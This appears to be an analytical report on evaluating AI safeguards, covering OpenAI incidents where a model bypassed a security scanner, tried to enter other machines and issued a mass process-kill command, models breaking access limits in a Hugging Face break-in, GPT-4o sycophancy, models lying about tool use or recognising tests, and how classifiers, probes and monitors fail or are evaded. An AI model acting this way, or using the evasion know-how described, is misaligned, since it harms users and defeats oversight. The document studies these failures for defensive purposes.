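In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A security scanner blocked the first attempt. The model then got around the scanner, saying openly to the user and in its reasoning that it was doing so. A safeguard that approves or blocks single actions can miss what those actions lead to together, as it can when a person splits an attack into harmless-looking requests.

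Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as a session went on, and trained the model to remember them for longer. It built a monitor that follows the whole session instead of checking one action at a time. If the monitor flags a possible attempt by the model to bypass a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

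OpenAI then recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and reran the model with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

### How much the replay proves

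The replay is weak evidence of how well the new safeguards work. OpenAI did not publish the number of situations or the share of actions caught. If the safeguards had caught 18 of 20 misaligned actions, for example, the measured rate would be 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 99%.

OpenAI also acknowledged that it couldn't reconstruct the original situations perfectly and that the model's behaviour varies at random. The model may not attempt the same action the second time, so a replay without trouble doesn't always mean that a safeguard worked. Because OpenAI designed the safeguards in response to incidents like these, the replay mostly tests them against failures the company already knew about.

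The severity ratings are OpenAI's own, and some are debatable. In one "low-severity" case, the model logged into its user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to enter other employees' machines, all without a good reason. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. Little damage resulted, but that was partly luck. A reviewer who also considered what the model attempted might have rated these cases as more severe.

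The earlier finding is much stronger. A small number of monitored users exposed failures that OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI needed only a few clear examples to know that something was wrong, but it would need far more evidence to show that it had fixed the problem.

The weeks without serious trouble also came from one setting, and a good record there does not show that models will behave well in another. On 20 July, the day OpenAI published its account, it linked its own models to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to an internal research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol playing a smaller part, during a test of cyberattack skills. The models broke limits on internet access and on communication with each other, and entered other companies' systems. OpenAI has not said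 whether the research model was related to the long-running one. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had intentionally left off the safeguards described the day before, to measure the models' cyber capabilities. Its monitors of the models' reasoning were not running on this test either. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The break-in is therefore not evidence that the new safeguards failed where OpenAI was using them.

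### Replaying conversations with a new model

Tests built from incidents cover failures people have already noticed. OpenAI also builds tests from ordinary conversations to find new failures and predict how common each kind will be after release. Its researchers described an early version of this method in December 2025. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) tested a fuller version on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations.

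Suppose someone plans a trip with GPT-5.2 and then asks when a museum opens. The researchers remove identifying information and delete everything after that question. They then have GPT-5.4, which hasn't been released yet, write its own answer. A third model, the grader, checks whether this answer is misaligned, for instance because GPT-5.4 claims to have looked up the museum's website when it hasn't.

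The researchers do this with a large random sample of conversations. An automated audit first searches the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers then finalise the grading instructions for each kind and count how often it occurs to produce a forecast. After release, they grade the new model's real conversations the same way and compare the results. They use only conversations from people who allow it, and leave out business accounts and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts don't cover all use.

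Across the releases, the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 7. The table compares some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with what happened.

| Incidents per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
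|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools or their results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting information as true when its reasoning indicates otherwise | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate. OpenAI could have learned from it that the problem was about to triple. But the last two forecasts predicted decreases when the behaviours actually increased, and the final forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

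A developer could also assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the replay forecasts were more accurate than this assumption for 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no more accurate on average. They were more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change that much, so it can't rely on the forecasts only in those cases.

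The replay had a clearer advantage over one of OpenAI's usual tests, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where a rate changed by at least that factor, the replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 12 times, and the usual test did so 7 times. The gap was narrower across all 27 comparable cases, including those with small changes, with 20 correct predictions from the replay and 16 from the usual test.

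The researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release, but replaced them on 20 April after improving the method. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day, so they did not fit the forecasts to the outcome. But OpenAI could not have used the April forecasts to decide whether to release the model, which came out in March. The researchers later corrected two errors in the comparison data, and both corrections made the replay look less impressive.

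To find the cause of the large errors, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. If the method reproduced real use perfectly, the rates should have matched. They often didn't, so the replay differed from the live service in some way that affected the model. With a perfect reproduction, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is fairly encouraging, because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what people will ask.

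The researchers also checked whether the audit could find a failure nobody had thought of. The calculator trick first appeared with GPT-5.1, and they found that a replay would have exposed it before that model's release. However, they ran this check in hindsight and on only one, fairly common behaviour. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages.

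### Why realistic prompts are harder to recognise as tests

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. OpenAI has written that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the outside tester Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in early versions of the model, but drew little from this because the model so often said it was being tested.

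Prompts written for a test are often recognisable, for instance because they read like exam questions. Replayed conversations have fewer such clues because real people wrote the user's side for their own reasons. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from tests or from real use. It classified 99 to 100% of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved schoolwork or people trying out what the model could do.

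The researchers also looked for reasoning about how someone might be checking or grading the model. This appeared in 62 to 76% of samples from two groups of alignment tests, but in only about 0.1% of both real and replayed conversations. GPT-5.2 was therefore probably not changing its behaviour in the replays to please graders.

Coding agents are harder to test this way, because they read files, run commands and use the internet. If the replay returns an implausible file, the model may notice. But giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore had another language model imitate the tools, and a judge tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones.

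At first the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the imitator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing. However, the judge was based on GPT-5.4, and a more capable model might detect things that it missed. A model that works for days also has more chances to detect an inconsistency than one that completes a single coding request.

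Independent researchers can use the same method, but they rarely have access to recent private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested it on public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were usually accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Outsiders can therefore check a developer's claims about chat reasonably well, but they have much less evidence about the kind of work in which OpenAI's long-running model caused trouble.

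### When users like the wrong behaviour

Users' reactions can also help a developer find failures it didn't expect. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had language models search ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user was becoming frustrated or upset, then judge whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. In one case, a user's annoyed reply revealed that ChatGPT had mishandled an ambiguous request. The user had asked for a small program to delete certain data from a spreadsheet, and ChatGPT, without asking what the user meant, wrote one that deleted entire rows.

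In conversations where the user's mood worsened, the model was about twice as likely to have broken OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. Sheahan used mood only to choose which conversations to examine, and did not treat better moods as a goal. But a search that starts with unhappy users will tend to miss behaviour that harms people while pleasing them.

OpenAI had released a model with this same problem in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company missed this.

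OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding replies that score well on several measures. For this update, it added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, but people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

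Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users to compare it with the old one, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results, despite the testers' impressions, and later described this as "the wrong call".

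The live test was a poor check because it measured some of what training had rewarded. OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to earn more approval was likely to do well whether or not it had become more helpful. Testing more users would have measured their approval more precisely, but it would not have shown whether the advice was good for them. The post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

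OpenAI finished the update's general release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday its monitoring, which included user feedback, had made the problem clear. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day and could not undo the advice people had already received.

OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned to let some users volunteer to try new versions early. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or a change in personality, even when it can't measure them well and A/B test results are good. Under that rule, the testers' unease about GPT-4o could have stopped the update.

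## Do lessons from a weaker or restricted model carry over to a stronger one?

When Anthropic tried out new cyber safeguards on Opus 4.7, it was counting on the results to apply to more capable models. OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment similarly assumed that the next system would resemble the current one. The reasoning has four premises:

1. People will ask the stronger model for similar things.
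2. Similar adversaries will try to misuse it.
3. The classifier will judge the stronger model's answers as well as it judged the weaker one's.
4. The same things will count as dangerous.

Not every lesson depends on all four; a count of wrongly blocked programmers, for instance, has little to do with adversaries. But a developer who concludes that a safeguard will keep a stronger model from doing harm relies on all four.

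### What people ask for

People find out what a model is good at and bring it that kind of work. Anthropic experimented with reducing Opus 4.7's cyber skills during training, and Mowshowitz judged that the resulting skills were close to Opus 4.6's. Opus 4.7 would usually have failed to produce a working exploit, even if no classifier had blocked the request. Even Opus 4.8 seldom produced one in the Firefox test. A user who got no exploit would have had little reason to return with a harder target. Opus 4.7's traffic therefore probably contained few of the ambitious cyber tasks, harmless or harmful, that people would bring to a Mythos-class model.

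People also give a stronger model tasks they would not have given its predecessor. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the payments company Stripe had used the model to make a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Mythos 5 had also spent over a week on genomics research, mostly on its own. A weaker model's logs contain few sessions like these, so developers can learn little from them about how often a classifier would wrongly interrupt such a session, or whether it would detect a harmful step on the fifth day.

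A restricted release avoids this problem, because the users have the strong model itself. But the developer chooses users who are unlikely to attack anyone. The first Glasswing partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. In June Anthropic said it would next prioritize providers of essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers. If this vetting works perfectly, the group contains no attackers, so the developer learns nothing from it about how attackers behave.

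The partners' use of Mythos 5 also did not test Anthropic's cyber blocks, which did not apply to them. Their sessions could still be useful as examples of legitimate work that looks like an attack, such as a bank testing its own defences. Such cases are hard for a classifier and scarce in the traffic of a public model that blocks this work.

### Attackers who wait

Some people who misused the last model, such as spammers, will probably try the new one. But a stronger model is more useful to attackers, so it can also attract people who had no use for the old one. Anthropic expected Fable 5 to attract such people because criminals could make money from cyberattacks with Mythos-level skills. In biology, Anthropic pointed to the 2026 threat assessment by US intelligence agencies, which consider it likely that several states maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A state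 laboratory has its own experts and may gain nothing from a model that knows less than they do.

An attacker may also have a reason to avoid the weaker model. Suppose he has found a jailbreak that works on the current model and would probably work on the next. Using it now is worth *v* to him, and using it on the next model would be worth *V*. If he uses it now, the developer has a probability *q* of noticing and fixing the weakness before the next model comes out. He values a later gain less than the same gain today, so he multiplies *V* by a discount *d* between 0 and 1.

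If he waits, he can expect *dV*. If he uses the jailbreak now, he gets *v* at once, and with probability 1 − *q* it survives and he gets *dV* later as well. Waiting is better when

*dV* > *v* + (1 − *q*)*dV*, which simplifies to *qdV* > *v*.

The left side of the simplified condition is what he can expect to lose later by using the jailbreak now, and the right side is what he gains now. The table shows examples with invented numbers.

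| Situation | *v* | *V* | *q* | *d* | Expected later loss (*qdV*) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much stronger model coming soon | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4 | Wait |
| Developer rarely notices jailbreaks | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Use it now |
| Attacker needs money this week | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Use it now |
| Next model only slightly stronger | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Use it now |

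In the top row, using the jailbreak now would gain the attacker 1 but lose him an expected 4 later, so waiting is better. With the other numbers in that row unchanged, this holds whenever *q* is above 12.5%. As a developer gets better at noticing and fixing jailbreaks, a patient attacker has more reason to save a good one, so the developer can conclude less from not seeing any.

Two cases give some evidence about *q*. Anthropic trained a classifier against the technique in Amazon's report in under three weeks. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported in 2025 that the company's bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak, which the company then patched. In both cases, Anthropic learned of the technique from a report. This suggests that Anthropic usually fixes the problems it knows about, but *q* also depends on whether it would notice an attacker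 who reports nothing.

On Opus 4.7, *v* was probably very small for cyberattacks, because Opus 4.6 offered about as much help without any cyber blocks. Even an impatient attacker would therefore have had little reason to try to get past Opus 4.7's safeguards.

The calculation leaves out the chance that, before the next release, someone else will find and report the same weakness or the developer will close it by accident while retraining the classifier. If that chance is *r*, waiting is worthwhile only when (1 − *r*)*qdV* exceeds *v*. With the numbers in the top row, waiting stops being worthwhile once *r* reaches 75%. The attacker also has to guess when the next model will arrive and whether the jailbreak will still work on it, and doubt about either makes using the jailbreak now more attractive.

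Many attackers are impatient. The criminals who used Claude to steal a software company's data within hours had a victim that day and no reason to hold back. A developer will see people like them on the weaker model and can learn how they work. The attackers missing from its logs are more likely to be patient and well funded, the kind Anthropic worries about most in biology. Their number is hard to estimate because a jailbreak saved for later leaves no trace in anybody's traffic. There are signs of unusual demand for the strongest models, though. For example, one criminal tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model.

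### Whether the classifier still works

A classifier that reads only text doesn't need information about which model wrote it. Cunningham and colleagues relied on this when they compared two classifier systems, one guarding Claude Opus 4 and the other the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. They argued that the difference between the models should hardly affect the comparison, because earlier research had shown that a system's resistance to jailbreaks depends mainly on its classifiers. This is the best argument for transfer, and it comes from people who build these systems. But they made it to justify their comparison, and they didn't test it by swapping the models. The gap between those models may also be smaller than the one between Opus 4.7 and Fable 5.

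One reason for doubt is that a stronger model may produce things that a small classifier doesn't understand. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) found a similar problem when AI monitors of three sizes read the written reasoning of models that had learned to exploit loopholes in maths tasks. Larger monitors did better in every case, though one with 72 billion parameters was not much better than one with 14 billion. Stronger cheating models were harder to catch, apparently because they wrote better reasoning.

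*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimated how often weaker AI systems would successfully oversee stronger ones in four games. The stronger systems were 400 Elo points ahead in general ability, a gap that in chess means the stronger player takes about ten of every eleven points. Oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debating game, but only 9% to 14% of the time in the other three, one of which involved spotting a hidden weakness in code. The rates fell further as the overseen system got stronger.

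In both studies the monitored model was working against its monitor. With Fable 5, some users try to get past the classifiers, but the model itself normally doesn't. The results therefore apply only loosely to misuse, mostly to cases where a user gets the model to help disguise its own answers.

A stronger model can also make an old jailbreak more dangerous. Jailbreaks often make a model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two on Claude Opus 4 and found that its accuracy on hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. A much better model could lose just as much accuracy and still give an attacker real help, so a jailbreak that a developer might reasonably treat as not urgent on the weaker model could become urgent on the stronger one.

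### Probes and moving thresholds

Probes are tied much more closely to one model because they read its internal activations. The final system that Cunningham and colleagues built uses a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, and another model represents the same text with different numbers. The old probe won't fit a new model that has more layers or wider ones. It will run on a model of the same shape, but its scores may have shifted.

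Shire and Kim (2026) measured this shift in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained probes to recognise harmful prompts and set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the underlying model with an updated version, without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 16 updates to publicly available models, two of them on a second set of prompts as well, for 18 comparisons in all.

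The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost exactly as well as before. But in 10 of the 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts they flagged at least doubled, and in one it fell to half or less. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

To see how both can be true, suppose that harmless prompts score between 20 and 60, harmful ones score between 80 and 95, and the threshold is 70. After an update, every score rises by 15. Harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones, so the ranking is perfect, but harmless prompts that used to score 55 or more now get flagged. If every score fell by 15 instead, harmful prompts that used to score between 80 and 85 would drop below the threshold. A developer that checks only the ranking would miss both changes, and customers would complain only about the harmless prompts being flagged.

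This is easy to fix by resetting the threshold. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and chose a new threshold that again flagged 1% of them. This worked without labeling new examples, which shows that old data can remain useful after a model changes.

Resetting the threshold can fail if someone has planted harmful prompts in the sample used to set it. When the researchers replaced ten of 1,000 stored prompts with harmful ones chosen for their high scores, the reset probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. The reset sets the threshold so that the probe flags ten of the thousand prompts. The planted prompts took all ten places, which pushed the threshold above the scores of almost all other prompts. A developer that reuses old traffic as its sample of harmless requests therefore has to consider who could have added prompts to it.

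Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, reported a much worse failure. They trained classifiers to recognise toxic comments from the numbers a language model uses to represent each text, then shifted those numbers slightly to imitate a model update. After a shift of about 2%, a classifier that had performed well did no better than guessing, and it made 72% of its errors with high confidence. But they simulated the shifts, used two small models, and acknowledged that real updates may behave differently. In Shire and Kim's tests on real updates, the ranking barely changed. Such a severe failure is therefore probably not typical, but retraining these classifiers at every model update, as Sahoo and colleagues advise, is sensible either way.

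A safety monitor can become less useful with a different model even if its scores stay the same. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that seven monitors all caught requests a model would refuse anyway more often than requests it would answer, so a monitor's value depends on the model it is used with as well as on its own recall.

None of these studies tests the step Anthropic took in June, from a classifier with a record on one production model to a far more capable production model. Shire and Kim's updates all kept the same number and width of layers. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) found that training a monitor on one subject also improved it on neighbouring ones. This is somewhat encouraging, but it concerns new subjects rather than stronger models.

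Developers can also strengthen a classifier as their models improve. Cunningham and colleagues built theirs first from Claude Haiku 3.5 and later from Haiku 4.5, so the classifier got stronger along with the models it protected. Before Fable 5's launch, an outside partner found its safeguards against harmful cyber requests more robust than those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. This suggests that a developer can improve its safeguards as fast as its models, at least against simple requests. But because the model and the classifiers changed together, the result doesn't show whether the older safeguards would have worked on the newer model. Anthropic could find out by having the same testers attack Mythos 5 with Opus 4.7's classifiers and with the newer ones.

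### What counts as dangerous

Anthropic gave the clearest evidence against the last premise when it launched Fable 5. It had long blocked certain bioweapons questions, but wrote that it was "no longer certain that blocking this narrow selection is enough". It was concerned that well-resourced groups would seek help with highly risky research, and models had become better at real scientific work.

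Its main example was a test on a harmless virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. The models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished data from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic had not trained its models for this, yet the Mythos-class models did better than sophisticated models built specifically for proteins. Shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the result falls short of showing that the models could design a dangerous virus. But the same kind of skill could help people develop either gene therapies or dangerous viruses.

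Labels from a weaker model's logs may not hold for a stronger model. Suppose a user asked the weaker model a question whose correct answer could cause harm, and the model gave a poor guess. A reviewer reasonably labelled the exchange harmless. A classifier trained on that label learns to let such questions through. Once a stronger model can answer them well, the label is out of date, even though the question is the same. More traffic from the weaker model would only produce more labels of the same kind.

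It can be hard to tell when the change happens. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Some of Fable 5's blocks, such as those on distillation and frontier AI development, covered subjects for which Anthropic previously had no comparable safeguard. Opus 4.7 didn't have these blocks, so its traffic could reveal little about how customers would react to them.

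The definition of danger can also shrink, as it did when Anthropic let the public use Fable 5.1 to search for vulnerabilities.

Classifiers built from written rules are easier to update for a new threat, which Sharma and colleagues counted as an advantage of their method. A developer can therefore reuse the method for a stronger model even if the old rules no longer fit. But someone has to notice that the rules need changing, and in the case of biology Anthropic cited a test of what the model could do, not anything it had seen in traffic.

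Safeguards designed for one model sometimes also suit a stronger one. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was better at biology than Mythos 5 but still below the next risk tier in its safety policy, so it kept the same biology safeguards. The two models were similar, though, and Anthropic tested the stronger one before relying on the existing safeguards.

### What does carry over

Lessons about harmless use carry over best. Most people who ask a new model to fix their code or explain a blood test would have asked the old one in much the same words, so older models' traffic was useful for testing Fable 5.1's classifiers. The main thing missing from that traffic is work that only the stronger model can do.

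The working habits of the developer's staff don't depend much on the model either. After the June suspension, Anthropic began setting up a team to watch its main channels around the clock for jailbreak reports. It also committed to start adding temporary protections as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind. People who have practised this on one model will be faster on the next. The Glasswing partners have gained similar experience in repairing software. Anthropic reported that they shared methods and worked with outside firms to sort through what the model found.

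A developer can use its past response times to forecast how quickly it will fix similar problems in a stronger model. If it took under three weeks to train a classifier against one bypass, it can expect to take about as long for a comparable bypass on the stronger model. But a bypass that stays open for three weeks could do more damage on a more capable model, so the same response time may no longer be fast enough.

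Vetting procedures can carry over almost unchanged, since they check a person's identity and employer. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that every tier of its Cyber Verification Program would include "new models moving forward". This saves honest professionals from reapplying for every release, but someone admitted by mistake may also receive a stronger model later. A check that was thorough enough for Opus 4.7 may therefore be inadequate for its successors.

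### The case for starting with a weaker model

The strongest defence of Anthropic's plan is that mistakes do less harm on a model that, in the company's words, "does not pose the same level of risk". The plan can help even if only some lessons transfer. Suppose a new safeguard has 20 faults, 8 of which would also show up on a weaker model. A developer that starts with the weaker model can find and fix those 8 while a failure exposes only modest abilities. If it starts with the stronger model, it has to find all 20 while any failure exposes that model's full abilities.

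A developer who stops seeing new failures in a weaker model can go wrong by assuming that none remain. A failure found in a weaker model is better evidence about a stronger one than an absence of failures. If somebody gets past a text classifier on Opus 4.7, the same trick will probably work on a stronger model behind the same classifier. If nobody does, the classifier may be good, or the people who could have beaten it may have had no reason to try.

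The weaker a test model's dangerous skills are, the less it attracts the attackers whose behaviour the developer wants to study, which limits how useful a safe test model can be. Paying people to attack the model helps, because a bounty such as the $25,000 that TIME reported is worth the same however weak the model is, and so gives people a reason to report a jailbreak now. A bounty won't tempt a state weapons programme, but it may lead someone else to find a weakness that the programme is keeping for later.

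## Why does a record without disasters say little about rare, severe misuse?

Months of use without a disaster are evidence in favour of giving more people access to a model, and we can use simple statistics to estimate how strong that evidence is. It is weaker than most people would guess if the feared event is rare and severe, such as someone using the model to help build a biological weapon.

### The rule of three

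Suppose each session with a model has the same small probability *p* of leading to such an event, independently of the others. The probability that one session passes without an event is 1 − *p*, so the probability that *n* sessions all do is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* were large, a clean record would be a remarkable stroke of luck. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of *p* that would have given the record less than a 5% chance of being clean. The largest value left satisfies

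(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A surgeon with 100 trouble-free operations can rule out only a complication rate above about 3%. This follows from the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) repeated the point when surgeons were claiming series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications.

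After ten million sessions without an event, the upper bound on the event rate is 3 in ten million. A popular model may later handle a billion sessions, and at that rate 300 of them would lead to an event.

The 300 is an upper bound, not a forecast. As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, 95% confidence in a bound means that if the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. The probability that the true rate lies below the bound need not be 95%, because it also depends on what one had reason to believe beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds out of caution can backfire when someone uses them in a later decision, and recommends being candid about prior knowledge instead. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining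 several of these bounds compounds the pessimism. So a developer shouldn't plan for 300 events, but it can't cite the clean record as evidence that there will be fewer.

The formula also assumes that the developer would have noticed every event. If it notices only a share *d* of them, the record limits *pd* instead of *p*, and the upper bound on *p* becomes 3/(*nd*). If it notices one event in ten, ten million sessions with no noticed events are consistent with up to 3,000 events per billion sessions. The developer doesn't know *d* either, because measuring it means finding the events it missed, and reviewing traffic for those is extremely expensive. *d* may be especially low for recent sessions, since a person who got help with a weapon last month may not have built anything yet.

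### Sessions are the wrong unit

Nearly all of those ten million sessions came from people who wanted a recipe, a cover letter or some working code. Those sessions could not have led to a catastrophe however bad the safeguards were. If they counted as tests of the safeguards, a developer could make any model look safer by signing up more harmless customers.

A better unit is an attempt by someone who is both willing and able to do severe harm. Ten million sessions might include 20 such attempts. If none succeeded, the exact calculation gives an upper bound on the success rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14% per attempt. The shortcut would give 15%, but Eypasch and colleagues recommend it only for more than 30 trials. If a general release attracted 1,000 such attempts, a 14% success rate would mean about 140 successes.

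The table shows how the bound depends on the number of these attempts and on how many successes the developer would notice.

| Capable, hostile attempts with no known success | Upper bound if it would notice every success | Upper bound if it would notice one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 100% |
| 20 | 14% | 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3% |

The 100% in the third row means that, by the usual 5% standard, the record can't rule out that all 20 attempts succeeded. If they had all succeeded, and the developer had a one in ten chance of noticing each success, it would still have a 12% chance of noticing none (0.9 to the power of 20).

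In practice the developer can't tell which row it is in. A restricted release to carefully vetted users may well belong in the first.

### Attempts that affect one another

Hostile attempts are the right unit to count, but the formula is valid only if the attempts are independent. Suppose the 20 attempts used only four techniques, five times each, and each technique either always works or never does. The developer then has four trials instead of 20, and the upper bound rises from 14% to 53%.

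The formula also assumes that the probability stays the same. An attacker who rewords each blocked request may have a much better chance on his hundredth attempt than on his first, so a long run of failures can help him eventually succeed. Some attackers also save a good jailbreak for a stronger model, so the record stays clean for longer.

A shared jailbreak violates both assumptions. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone finds a universal jailbreak and posts it publicly, and that people then use it for 10,000 harmful requests before the developer fixes the vulnerability. The long-run average is 100 harmful successes a year, but 99 years out of 100 have none. A developer watching for ten years would have a 90% chance of seeing none. If it then applied the rule of three to the millions of sessions in its record, it would get a reassuringly small bound, even though the whole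 risk came from one discovery that hadn't happened yet.

### Why an unseen event can dominate the expected harm

The expected harm from an event is its probability multiplied by how bad it would be, so an event that has never happened can account for most of the total expected harm.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that its safeguards are sound and a 10% chance that they have a serious flaw, which would create a 5% chance of catastrophe each year. The overall risk of catastrophe in the coming year is then 0.5%. If the catastrophe would be as bad as a million spam campaigns, the expected harm equals that of 5,000 campaigns. Even if the developer saw and stopped 1,000 actual campaigns that year, most of the expected harm would still come from a kind of catastrophe nobody had seen.

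Now suppose the year passes without a catastrophe. A flawed system had a 95% chance of the same result, so the record is only weak evidence that the system is sound. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a flaw falls from 10% to 0.1 × 0.95 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95), which is about 9.5%. The risk of a catastrophe in the next year is then about 0.48%.

Strigini (2025), a reliability researcher at City, University of London, made a similar calculation for airliners in a slide presentation. If 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident at most once in ten million flights, but the other 10% have one every hundred flights, a passenger on a new model faces about a one in a thousand chance of an accident on each flight, almost all of it due to the bad 10%. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini argue that risk estimates should include the chance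 that the safety assessment was wrong, and cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of badly wrong assessments.

For the airliner, though, safe flights soon become useful evidence. A bad model would have less than a 1% chance of completing 500 flights without an accident, so 500 safe flights reduce the probability that the model is bad from 10% to under 0.1%. A clean record is informative when a flaw would probably have caused a disaster by now, but a clean year was almost as likely with flawed safeguards as with sound ones.

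### What reliability engineers found

Engineers who build software for aircraft and power stations have dealt with this problem for decades. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether anyone could show that a computer meets a common requirement for airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

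They imagined an observer who starts with no idea of the failure rate and then watches the system run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. The probability that it runs for another *t* hours without one is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

If *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half, so a thousand hours without an incident give even odds of another thousand. An observer must see a billion such hours to have even odds of another billion. By the same formula, ten million sessions without an incident give only about a 1% chance that the next billion will all be free of incidents.

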